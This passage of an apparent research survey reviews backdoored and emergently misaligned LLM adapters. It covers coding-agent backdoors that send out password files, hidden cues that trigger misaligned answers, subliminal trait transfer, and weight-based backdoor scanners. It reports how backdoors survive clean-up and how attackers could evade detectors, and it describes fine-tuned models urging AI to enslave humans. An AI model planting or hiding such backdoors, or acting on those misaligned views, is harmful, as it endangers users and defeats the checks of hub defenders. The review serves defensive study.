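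Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied backdoored models that a developer turns into coding agents. A certain comment in the code made the agent send a file of passwords and keys to the attacker. The backdoor worked every time before the developer, unaware of it, fine-tuned the model on harmless tasks and applied reinforcement learning. The researchers also tested a backdoor that the attacker had prepared to survive this training. The table gives the share of triggered tests in which the agent still sent the file.

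| Model | Ordinary backdoor, after fine-tuning | Ordinary backdoor, after reinforcement learning | Prepared backdoor, after fine-tuning | Prepared backdoor, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning accounted for most of the removal, and reinforcement learning changed little. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) found an even larger gap in two models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights, where clean-up training nearly eliminated a simple backdoor but hardly affected one designed to persist.

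Comparing ordinary test scores would have shown a user that something was wrong with one of Zhan and colleagues' backdoored models, though not what. The clean 30B model solved 33.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems, but the version with the ordinary backdoor solved only 6.7%. The same comparison would not have exposed the 7B model, because the clean version solved none of the tasks and the backdoored one solved 4.3%.

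A defender who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger can't train against it directly. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested an indirect method in 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger and then trains it away, hoping to remove the unknown one as well. Planting the second backdoor erased about 56% of the originals. After the defender trained the second backdoor away, the original attack worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs. This is promising, but a real defender couldn't measure that rate, so they couldn't tell whether the method had failed on a particular model.

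Huang and colleagues found internal signs that one of the cleaned models still detected the original trigger. Such traces may not cause the behaviour. Antoun and colleagues examined models that switch language after a trigger and found internal features that detected the trigger almost perfectly, but turning many of these features off hardly affected the switch. An analyst who finds a trace of a backdoor may therefore not know how to remove the backdoor.

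### Merging, stacking and compression

Users usually merge an adapter with others, stack several on one base model, or compress the result. There is little direct evidence about how these changes affect a backdoor.

The attack in *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) uses merging to put a backdoor into a clean adapter. The attacker controls the merge, so the result doesn't show how often a backdoor survives when an unsuspecting user merges adapters for other reasons.

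Careless merging can also damage what adapters have learned. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) found that simple merging lowered scores by 10.5 percentage points on a mathematics test and 18.3 on a programming test, while a method that scaled the updates down by half caused no clear loss. A backdoor is also learned behaviour, so a careless merge might weaken it, but there is no reason to expect this from a careful merge that preserves the useful skills. In the same study, two of four adapters for a Mistral model did not match the version of the base model they were supposed to fit. A tester who loads an adapter on the wrong version may not see its real behaviour.

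Merging an adapter into its own base model can change the model's answers. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026), which is not about backdoors, compared 51 adapters before and after merging at 16-bit precision. Only three met its requirements that the answers agree on at least 99% of 3,406 prompts and that the main results stay nearly the same. One training method lost some of its effect, apparently because rounding removed its small, widely spread weight changes.

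Lelle tested neither stacking nor compression. With two stacked adapters, a weight matrix becomes

W = W₀ + c₁B₁A₁ + c₂B₂A₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the scaling factors. The backdoored update is still there in full, but each layer now receives inputs that the other adapter has altered, so the formula doesn't show whether the trigger still works.

Compression rounds each weight to one of a few levels. Suppose the levels are 0.01 apart and an adapter that is already merged into the model changes each weight by 0.0002. The adapter would then change the rounded value of only about one weight in 50. This could weaken a backdoor, but it would affect the adapter's useful skills in the same way, and people choose compression methods that preserve those skills. An attacker can also craft weights that misbehave only after compression, so users should test the exact combination of adapters and precision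 they will run.

### Limits of the experiments

Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 15 billion weights, and the largest model had 70 billion. Larger models seem no harder to poison, judging by Lelle's results and those of Souly and colleagues, but it is unclear how size affects the removal of backdoors. In the replication, the backdoor that was hardest to remove was in an 8-billion-weight model, the smaller of the two sizes tested.

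Most of the triggers were fixed phrases or tags, and the behaviours were easy to count because a program can immediately recognise gibberish or a wrong label. A model that gives slightly worse security advice on a certain topic is harder to score, and results from fixed phrases may not carry over to such a backdoor.

Most of the attackers also did not try to defeat the defence. Lelle tested detectors on adapters that were not designed to evade them, so the detection rates may be too optimistic for an attacker who knows how the detectors work. *how to reduce capability degradation from off model sft* describes ways to train backdoors out while restoring most of a model's abilities, partly with data that the backdoored model generates. One stated limitation is that it did not test an attacker who adapts to the defence, for instance by making the model produce poisoned data for its own clean-up.

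## Experiments where harmful behaviour appears unintended

A publisher can also make a harmful model by accident. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The requests did not mention security, and the answers contained only code, without comments or warnings. As expected, the resulting model wrote insecure code (in more than 80% of new tasks). But it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it claimed that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and gave illegal advice.

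*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to measure this broad misalignment, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The researchers asked models eight open questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. A second model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. Most studies count an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, which excludes gibberish. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original never did. With GPT-4.1, a later model, the rate was about 50%.

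The researchers also trained three kinds of comparison model: one on secure code, one on examples of complying with harmful requests, and one on the same insecure code, but with users who asked for it, for instance to teach a class. None became broadly misaligned in the same way. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the apparent intent behind the answers matters more than the code.

The insecure-code models usually still refused openly harmful requests, so a safety test that counts refusals could pass them. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model, misalignment kept growing along with the coding behaviour. There was no clear point at which the model had learned only to write insecure code, so stopping the training early would not have been a simple fix.

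### Rank-1 test models

Outside researchers can't inspect GPT-4o's weights, so later in 2025 Edward Turner and colleagues made smaller test models from open-weight ones. They trained them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports instead of insecure code. Betley and colleagues report that training on these texts produced misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and that the effect appeared in models with as few as 500 million weights. A single rank-1 adapter was enough to cause it.

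Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect with such an adapter on Qwen2.5-14B. At rank 1, the matrices B and A shrink to a single column b and a single row a. With their setting of α = 256, the adapted matrix turns an input x into

W₀x + 256(a·x)b

Here a·x is a single number, so the adapter can only add a multiple of one fixed vector, b, to the output. For a 4096 × 4096 matrix, a and b together hold 8,192 numbers, or about 16 kilobytes at 16-bit precision.

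The adapter more likely strengthens a general tendency already in the base model, since so few numbers could hardly store harmful answers on dozens of subjects. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, tested this idea in the Qwen2.5 family. They computed a direction by subtracting the average internal activity during aligned answers from the average during misaligned ones. Adding this direction to a model that shared only its pre-training with the source raised misaligned answers to 2.8%, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. Removing it from a misaligned model cut the rate from 21% to 10%, so the direction is part of the cause but not all of it.

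### Conditional misalignment

In the original experiment, the fine-tuned models gave more misaligned answers when a question asked for its answer in Python code, even if they had seemed fine on the ordinary questions. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) investigated whether common ways of preventing broad misalignment merely hide it behind such cues. If they do, the model has an implicit backdoor, which works like a planted one except that nobody chose the trigger.

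They first mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Earlier work at OpenAI had found that broad misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure, which suggested that dilution might prevent it. Dilution seemed to work very well on the standard questions. With up to 90% insecure code in the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%.

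The researchers then asked the same questions with a system prompt, an instruction that comes before the user's message, telling the model to fill in a template and write its answer as a Python string. With 20% insecure code in the training mix, GPT-4o now gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 31.2%. At 90% insecure code, the rates were 25.0% and 43.3%. Some misalignment appeared even with 5% insecure code.

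The prompt's exact wording was not essential. Putting the question inside the code of a small web application also raised the rate, and a note that the user was a professional Python programmer raised it by a smaller amount. The answers were harmful on subjects far from programming, as in the original experiment.

A tester who thought of this cue would find the problem quickly. At a rate of 22.3%, at least one of ten answers would be misaligned about 92% of the time. But a tester couldn't learn of the cue from the standard questions, and would have to guess it or know what was in the training data.

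#### Poisoned fish recipes

Code and conversation look very different, which might make it easy for a model to keep them apart. Dubiński and colleagues therefore built a second dataset in which the harmful and harmless examples were all recipes. Those for fish and seafood included a poisonous ingredient, such as oleander leaves in baked cod, and the rest were safe.

Researchers trained GPT-4o on a mix with 20% poisoned recipes and asked it pairs of similar questions. It gave no misaligned answers when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. For a question about making a quick buck, the rate rose from zero to 4.3% when the researchers added "in the maritime industry". The model did as well as the original GPT-4o on a standard test of truthfulness.

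The study's main text reports no misaligned answers to ordinary questions at any mixing level, but its appendix shows some from GPT-4.1, even with 10% poisoned recipes. Ordinary tests might therefore have caught that model.

#### Retraining on harmless data

A publisher who noticed broad misalignment might try to train it away. Dubiński and colleagues took models trained only on insecure code and trained them further on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. GPT-4o then gave misaligned answers to the standard questions at most about 0.1% of the time. With the coding prompt, the rate was 0.41%, and the misaligned answers came from two of the eight questions.

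This is a large improvement on the original insecure-code GPT-4o, which had reached 65% when the prompts resembled its training data. The remaining misalignment would be hard to find, because even a tester who used the right prompt would need about 730 answers for a 95% chance of seeing one misaligned answer. But at a rate of 0.41%, a service that handles a million such prompts a day would give thousands of misaligned answers daily, if real prompts triggered them as often as the test questions did.

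#### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting tries to stop a model from generalising bad behaviour it learns in training. The trainer adds an instruction to the training examples that calls for the behaviour, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model. Because the instruction accounts for the bad answers, training puts less pressure on the model to become worse in general. Anthropic has used the technique in training its Claude models and reported that it reduced broad misalignment by 75 to 90%.

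Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". This suppressed the misalignment when they tested the model without a system prompt. But the model gave misaligned answers again under harmless system prompts such as "You are a direct, honest assistant". These prompts did not have this effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a version trained on secure code. A company that deployed the inoculated model would probably use a similar system prompt.

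In another experiment, the researchers used a dataset in which 90 answers about personal tastes matched Adolf Hitler's biography, and all 90 questions asked for the same unusual answer format. GPT-4.1 trained on this dataset without inoculation gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers to questions in this format. The researchers then trained it with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". With no system prompt, most of the resulting models almost never claimed to be Hitler, but when the instruction was put back, they claimed it nearly every time. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also triggered this claim at a substantial rate.

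Results varied a lot between training runs. With the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never named Hitler, while others named him in 90% of answers. A different inoculation prompt worked much better, and the persona returned only with wording close to that prompt. So not every inoculated model has such a wide range of triggers.

Inoculation left less misalignment when the model trained on answers it had written itself. After GPT-4.1 learned to give wrong answers to trivia questions, 11.6% of its answers on other subjects were misaligned when it was given the exact inoculation prompt, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the training answers. Similar prompts with a harmless or opposite meaning had no effect. Anthropic's training also uses the model's own outputs, which may partly explain its better results.

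### Closed and open models

Most of these numbers come from GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned through OpenAI's online service. OpenAI does not publish its full method, and nobody outside the company can examine the resulting weights. The researchers repeated some of the experiments with LoRA adapters on open-weight models, mainly DeepSeek-V3.1.

| Experiment | GPT-4o or GPT-4.1, through OpenAI's service | Open-weight models with LoRA |
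|---|---|---|
| Insecure code mixed with ordinary conversations | Both | DeepSeek-V3.1, with the same pattern |
| Bad security advice mixed with ordinary conversations | None | DeepSeek-V3.1, where a request to explain things to a beginner set off the behaviour |
| Poisoned fish recipes | Both | None |
| Retraining on harmless conversations | Both | DeepSeek-V3.1, where some misalignment remained after about 43,000 examples |
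| Insecure code for teaching | Both, but only GPT-4.1 showed a clear effect | None |
| Inoculation with insecure code or the Hitler data | GPT-4.1 | None |
| Inoculation with wrong trivia answers | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B |

The DeepSeek results show that conditional misalignment can occur outside OpenAI's service, in an adapter that someone could upload to a hub. They don't justify applying GPT-4.1's rates to a typical shared adapter, because DeepSeek-V3.1 has 671 billion weights and most hobbyists work with models a small fraction of that size.

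Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, tested models closer to that size, training rank-32 adapters for Qwen 2.5 14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on harmful medical advice. Every training request included an instruction to put the answer between a start tag and an end tag, and the data contained no harmless examples. When new questions included this instruction, the three models gave misaligned answers 12 to 23% of the time. Without it, the rate was at most 1%.

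So a formatting instruction that appears in every training example can hide the problem even if the publisher mixes in no harmless data, and many real datasets have a fixed format. The problem was less well hidden with financial advice, where models gave misaligned answers 6 to 16% of the time without the cue.

Rewording the instruction lowered Qwen's rate from 21.8% to between 10 and 11%. Saxena concludes that the models respond to the meaning of the instruction and not its exact wording. This goes a little too far, because the reworded instructions still contained the two tags. The result still shows that a tester wouldn't have to find the exact training phrase.

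### Subliminal learning

In all these cases, a careful reader of the training data could have found the insecure code, the poison or the bad advice. Subliminal learning is different because the data contain nothing visibly connected to what the model learns. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, demonstrated it as follows:

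1. They told a model, the teacher, that it loved owls.
2. They had the teacher continue lists of random numbers.
3. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and basic punctuation.
4. They trained a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers.

The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before the training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Training on numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect.

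Misalignment can pass from teacher to student in the same way. Cloud and colleagues used a GPT-4.1 model trained on insecure code as the teacher. They also removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the student's training data. The student gave misaligned answers almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of well-behaved teachers. The test questions asked for one word per line, much like the lists in the training data, so this rate may also depend partly on the format as a cue.

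In a more realistic test, the teacher wrote out solutions to school mathematics problems. The researchers kept only solutions with the right answer and no sign of misalignment, discarding 56%. The student still gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time, including some that recommended murder.

#### Why a shared base model matters

The effect normally requires the teacher and student to come from the same base model. Training Qwen2.5-7B on numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano did not reliably change it, and neither did the reverse. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 could influence each other, probably because they started from the same weights.

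Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps explain this. Let θ₀ be the teacher and student's shared initial weights. The teacher takes one small training step that reduces some error L, for example its error in imitating insecure code. This changes its weights by Δ = −ε∇L, where ∇L is the direction in which L grows fastest and ε is a small positive number.

The student then learns to imitate the teacher's outputs on unrelated inputs, such as lists of numbers. Let J be the matrix that describes how the outputs on those inputs respond to a small change in each weight. The teacher's outputs have moved by approximately JΔ. If the student takes a small step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its weights change by

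Δₛ = ηJᵀJΔ

where η is the step size. The product of the two changes shows whether they point the same way:

Δ · Δₛ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. Unless the product is exactly zero, the student's step also reduces L, so copying numbers makes the student slightly better at writing insecure code.

If the student starts from different weights, it has a different J and different initial outputs, so the product is no longer a square and can have either sign. The theorem covers only one very small step, so it doesn't predict how strong the effect will be after a full training run.

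#### Why reviewing the data fails

The signal consists of small statistical patterns that affect only models with similar weights, so human readers and programs that look for harmful content have nothing to find. Cloud and colleagues checked the most common number sequences by hand and asked language models to search for references to the trait, but neither method reliably found any. They also put the examples into a model's prompt instead of training on them, and its preferences did not change.

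An auditor who reran the training and read every example could therefore still approve a misaligned adapter. Knowing which model generated the data would be more useful, because the auditor could then test that model directly. The requirement that the two models share a base is easy to meet on hubs, since many fine-tunes are built from the same few base models and publishers can use one fine-tune to write training data for another.

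In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of transfer with adapters for open-weight models of 7 to 14 billion weights. Their misaligned Llama teachers gave misaligned answers 83% of the time on average. The teachers answered harmless everyday prompts, and a filter removed any answers that looked misaligned. Students trained on the remaining answers gave misaligned answers 58% of the time, up from about 7% for the original model. The rate was only 26% when the training data was answers to mathematics problems.

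The everyday prompts included requests for advice, so the filter may have missed some bad judgement that was too mild to notice. The mathematics result is better evidence for a purely hidden signal. It also suggests that transfer is weaker when the training data are less related to the behaviour.

Misalignment also passed to students that never trained on the teacher's text. These students wrote their own answers, and the teacher only rated how likely each word was. The transfer was stronger than with ordinary fine-tuning, and filtering out the students' misaligned answers did not prevent it.

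#### Is it an effect of LoRA?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that subliminal learning is a fragile side effect of low-rank training. In Qwen2.5-7B, a preference for cats transferred most strongly at rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank 64. Transfer weakened at much lower or higher ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. They found no transfer in Llama 3.1.

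The effect also depended on the system prompt. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. At rank 8, the student mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers with that prompt, but in only 1% with Qwen's usual prompt.

Subliminal learning doesn't seem to be only a LoRA artefact. Cloud and colleagues also found it in a small image classifier trained without LoRA, and their theorem doesn't assume low rank. Askin and colleagues did use LoRA, but they found that misalignment transferred strongly in Llama 3.1, where Nief and colleagues found no transfer of animal preferences.

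Even if the argument is right, it is little reason to worry less about shared adapters, because most people who publish adapters use LoRA. Traits are also harder to find because they depend on the system prompt. A publisher who trains with one system prompt and tests with another may see no sign of the trait, while a user who happens to use the first prompt sees it in full.

### Disputes over emergent misalignment

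Researchers have also questioned the evidence for emergent misalignment, partly because of how it is measured. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored one set of answers in several ways, changing the judging model and how they treated scores right at the threshold. The share of answers counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also point out that many studies test models on only about 50 questions, and some on fewer than 10.

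A single rate can mislead in other ways. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that a loss of ability can be counted as a change in behaviour. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) gives the example of a model trained on risky financial advice that then gives a risky answer about making money quickly. The model learned this behaviour directly, so the answer is not evidence that misalignment has spread to new subjects.

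These are good reasons not to compare rates from different studies. They matter less for comparisons within a study, where the same judge scores the harmful model and its controls. The gap between 0.4% and 22.3% for GPT-4o is also much larger than the differences Gupta and colleagues found between judges. Drake and Eberstadt checked their judge against GPT-4o on 678 answers, and the two agreed on 97.8%.

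#### Harmless data

A second challenge is that a model may become misaligned without harmful training data. Gupta and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on unpopular but harmless tastes in areas such as art, and 5.9% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. With toilet humour, the figure was 4.5%. Perhaps any unusual training weakens a model's earlier safety training, and the insecure code is just one example.

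Drake and Eberstadt tested this explanation on Qwen2.5-32B by measuring how far each fine-tune had drifted back towards the version of the model without safety training. Fine-tunes on secure and insecure code had drifted equally far, but only the LoRA models trained on insecure code moved towards the misalignment direction and gave clearly more misaligned answers. Erosion alone therefore does not explain the effect in this model. It might still explain the results in Llama, which they did not test.

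It makes little practical difference to an adapter's publisher which explanation is right. If harmless but odd data can also produce misaligned answers, more publishers, including those who make adapters for jokes or role-play, risk releasing a misaligned adapter by accident.

#### Training method and model size

The original insecure-code result depends heavily on how the model is trained. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B adapters of different ranks on the same data. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64, and was about 0.3% with full fine-tuning. They suggest that a small adapter has too little room to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so training strengthens a general tendency instead.

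The versions with 7 and 14 billion weights stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. Turner and colleagues had similarly found that insecure code caused broad misalignment among Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models only in versions specialised for programming. A hobbyist who trains a small general-purpose model on flawed code may therefore be fairly safe from this effect.

Training on bad medical advice is more dangerous, producing about 22% misaligned answers with full fine-tuning of the 32-billion-weight model and about 24% with the 7-billion one. Blocking the known misalignment direction during training did not help here. When Drake and Eberstadt pushed the model away from that direction, the rate rose from about 24% to 50%, so they advise against removing the direction as a general remedy.

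#### Reversing the effect

Rao and colleagues found that a misaligned model's rapid recovery when trained on good data mostly disappeared once the good and bad answers were similar in length. Some earlier work had suggested that a small amount of good data quickly repairs such a model. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B on bad financial advice, then on good advice, then on bad advice again. In the first version of the experiment, the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. About 40 good examples seemed to fix the model, and it stayed aligned during the second round of bad advice. After the researchers matched the lengths, bad advice could misalign the model again.

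They also looked for a sudden turn in the adapter's weights, which Turner and colleagues had reported as a sign that misalignment was beginning. The turn appeared in the first round of training but not in later ones, so it is not a reliable warning sign.

Rao and colleagues conclude that the evidence for emergent misalignment is weaker than earlier papers claimed. Since they reproduced the basic effect, their results mainly weaken the claims that it is easy to repair and has simple warning signs. Askin and colleagues are more optimistic about repair. They found that good examples from almost any subject and type of task brought misaligned answers close to zero. However, this was an average over a broad set of prompts. A small amount of misalignment that remains only under certain conditions, like that found by Dubiński and colleagues, might not show up in such an average.

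### What an honest publisher could release

Suppose a publisher trains a coding adapter on 10,000 examples. Another model wrote 2,000 of them, which contain code with security flaws that the publisher didn't notice, and the rest are ordinary conversations. The adapter scores well on standard tests, refuses openly harmful requests and answers everyday questions normally. If it behaves like the models in these experiments, it may still give harmful answers on many subjects when a program requests output in a code template. A coding adapter's users would see such templates routinely.

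A publisher could also release a medical adapter trained on old or careless advice, which spreads more easily than bad code. Or the publisher could train a model on clean-looking data generated by a popular fine-tune and pass on a trait that the fine-tune's maker never noticed. In each case the publisher could sign the files, describe the training truthfully and let others reproduce it exactly.

How often this happens is unknown. The researchers mostly used artificial datasets in which every harmful example had the same kind of fault, and real datasets are messier. Betley and colleagues mention one study that used incorrect answers written by people. It also found broad misalignment, but mostly alongside incoherent answers, which users would notice more easily.

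Unlike those who download the adapter, the publisher has access to the training data. Dubiński and colleagues found their cues by making test questions resemble the training examples. A publisher can easily do the same by asking ordinary questions with the same system prompt, answer format and kind of task as in the data, then comparing the answers with the base model's. The kind of task deserves particular attention because Askin and colleagues found that misalignment from bad medical advice carried over more strongly to advice on other subjects than to other medical tasks, such as summaries.

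Someone who downloads the adapter can run these tests only if the publisher describes the data and their format. Otherwise the downloader has to guess the cue or use audit tools that look for signs of what a fine-tune has learned.

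## Tests of backdoor scanners

Someone who downloads an adapter usually has no training data to inspect and no trigger to try. A scanner is an automatic test that flags suspicious models without being told the trigger. Some scanners use only the weight file, so they are fast enough to check every model on a hub. Others run the model and examine its answers or its internal activity. Lelle built a small detector of each kind, and the weight-based one stopped working on a larger model. Other researchers have since tested scanners on many more models, with results that range from perfect to worse than guessing.

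### Singular values

An adapter changes a weight matrix by the product BA of its two thin matrices. The numbers in B and A are a poor guide on their own, because many different pairs have the same product. For any invertible r × r matrix G,

(BG)(G⁻¹A) = BA

so an uploader can change every number in the file without changing the model's behaviour at all. Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, get around this by describing the product instead of its factors. They use the singular value decomposition, which writes the update as a sum of simple pieces:

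BA = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

Each term in the singular value decomposition of an adapter's weight update responds to one input direction, vₖ, and pushes the output along one direction, uₖ. The singular value σₖ is the term's strength, and the strongest term comes first. Every pair of adapter factors with the same product has the same singular values. A scanner can compute these values from an r × r matrix, where r is the adapter's rank, so scanning an adapter takes little time.

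Two statistics describe how the strength is spread over the pieces:

concentration = σ₁ / (σ₁ + … + σᵣ)

entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pᵣ log pᵣ), where pₖ = σₖ / (σ₁ + … + σᵣ)

If a rank-4 update has singular values of 4, 4, 4 and 4, its concentration is 0.25 and its entropy is 1.39, the highest possible for four values. If the singular values are 10, 1, 1 and 1, the concentration is 0.77 and the entropy is 0.79.

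Weight-based scanners rely on the idea that a backdoor is a simple rule connecting a trigger with a response. Training might therefore put most of the update into one direction, while an ordinary task needs many. This is plausible but far from certain. A harmless adapter that teaches one simple habit, such as a fixed answer format, might look much the same, and a rank-1 adapter has only one direction, so its concentration is 1 whatever it has learned.

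### The 20-number signature

*Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina et al., 2026) turned this idea into a classifier. The first version, from February 2026, used 500 adapters for Llama 3.2 3B, 400 clean and 100 poisoned. A typical poisoned adapter made the model print "HACKED" when the input contained the rare token "cf".

The detector looked at one layer of the model, layer 21. It added together the updates to the layer's four attention matrices (query, key, value and output) and computed five numbers from the sum: the largest singular value, the overall size, the concentration, the entropy, and the kurtosis, which is high when a few extreme values stand out from the rest. A logistic classifier then combined them:

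P(poisoned) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·z + b))

Here z lists the five numbers, each rescaled to measure how far it lies from the average for clean adapters. The classifier learns the weights w and the constant b from labelled examples, and flags any adapter whose score exceeds a threshold.

On 50 clean and 50 poisoned test adapters, the first version raised one false alarm and missed two backdoors, an accuracy of 97%. The paper gives the false-positive rate as under 2%, but one in 50 is exactly 2%. With so few clean adapters, the true rate could be as high as about 10%.

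The latest version computes the five numbers separately for each of the four matrices instead of adding the matrices together, which gives a signature of 20 numbers. This keeps information that the sum could blur, and the most useful number differed between model families. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also extended the test to Qwen and Gemma. The new detector made no mistakes in any of the three families, again with 50 clean and 50 poisoned test adapters in each. With only 50 clean adapters per family, the true false-positive rate could still be up to about 6%, or 2% if one pools all three families.

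Detection depends heavily on the choice of layer. On a combined measure of how well clean and poisoned adapters separate, with a maximum of 1, layer 21 scored 0.79 and layer 9 scored 0.07. Changing the rank from 8 to 32 made much less difference. An attacker might therefore be more likely to avoid detection by training the early layers, although the backdoor may also be weaker there.

In some adapters, the signature could be read as words. The researchers took the strongest direction in one matrix of the Llama adapters and listed the 20 words it promoted most. When 5% of the training examples were poisoned, a word from the "HACK" family ranked about fifth on average. At 1%, the list usually contained no such word.

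Before a hub could use the method on a new model family, someone would have to train a set of labelled clean and poisoned adapters for that family, because adapters from different families differ more than clean and poisoned ones do. The method also assumes that the attacker doesn't know about it. An attacker who did could add a penalty during training that spreads the update over more directions, though this might weaken the backdoor.

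The signature may also appear only in a particular kind of backdoor. A fixed word like "HACKED" is about the simplest response a model can learn. Similar measures did little better than chance on Lelle's backdoored security filter.

### Attacks absent from the training set

A classifier trained on many examples of one attack may learn to detect only that attack. *PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) introduced PADBench, the largest collection for studying this problem, with 13,300 clean and poisoned adapters covering several base models, tasks and trigger types. Their detector, also called PEFTGuard, is a neural network that takes the adapters' raw updates as input. It reached 99 to 100% accuracy in most of their tests. Sun and colleagues also reported that it could recognise attacks missing from its training set, and that it still worked when they added noise to the adapters or altered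 them specifically to fool it.

Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026) used the same collection for a stricter comparison in *Z-PEFT*. Their own detector, also called Z-PEFT, divides each attention matrix into its heads, which work in parallel, and computes 16 statistics from each head's singular values. A logistic classifier takes these statistics as input. The detector was nearly perfect on attacks it had trained on.

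They then left each attack out of the training set in turn and tested the detectors on it. The table gives the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned adapter gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

| Attack left out | Trigger | Z-PEFT | PEFTGuard | Five-number detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InsertSent | A fixed sentence | 0.949 | 0.802 | 0.366 |
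| RIPPLES | A rare word | 0.926 | 0.822 | 0.445 |
| Syntactic | A sentence structure | 0.910 | 0.850 | 0.460 |
| StyleBkd | A writing style | 0.989 | 0.884 | 0.602 |

The comparison slightly disadvantages both of the methods tested against Z-PEFT. Loading the raw weights of all 850 training adapters at once would have taken about 3.3 tebibytes of memory, so PEFTGuard had to read them from disk and completed fewer than three passes within its 24-hour limit. Z-PEFT finished in 31 minutes. PEFTGuard might improve with more training, but a hub would have to pay for the extra computing time.

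The five-number detector is the first version of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' method. It averaged 0.468 here, so the original 97% result did not carry over to other models and attacks. The 20-number version was not tested, and PADBench could not test it fully because the collection contains updates only for the query and value matrices.

Z-PEFT also performed poorly on some triggers, attacks and adapter types that were absent from its training data. When it was trained only on sentence-structure triggers, its AUROC on rare-word triggers was 0.601. In a broader test with many datasets and ranks, its AUROC was 0.635 on one such attack against instruction-following models. The worst result was on AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA that gives some matrices a higher rank than others. Without AdaLoRA adapters in the training set, the AUROC on them was 0.263, which means the detector usually rated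 clean adapters as more suspicious than poisoned ones.

A defender could invert such a score, but would first need labelled AdaLoRA examples to discover the problem. A simpler precaution is for a hub to decline to score adapters made with training methods that its classifier wasn't trained on, since an adapter's configuration file normally names the method.

An AUROC also does not show how many false alarms a hub would get, since that depends on the threshold it sets. Pitzalis and colleagues set their threshold using the true number of poisoned adapters in the test set, which a hub would not know for its own adapters. They acknowledge that their accuracy figures therefore measure how well the scores separate poisoned adapters from clean ones. They did not test an attacker who tries to imitate a clean adapter's statistics.

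Some properties of an adapter are easier to predict from its weights than others. Han and colleagues trained a network to predict properties of clean adapters for Llama 3.2 3B from their weights. Its predictions of the adapters' scores on a set of science questions had a correlation of 0.99 with the actual scores. It was much worse at identifying which emotions the training texts had expressed, with an AUROC of only 0.61.

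### Microsoft's scanner

Researchers who run the model can use its internal activity as well. In 2024 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tried this on sleeper agents, the backdoored models that Anthropic had built earlier that year. They used a linear probe, which is a single weighted sum of a model's activations:

score = w·h + b

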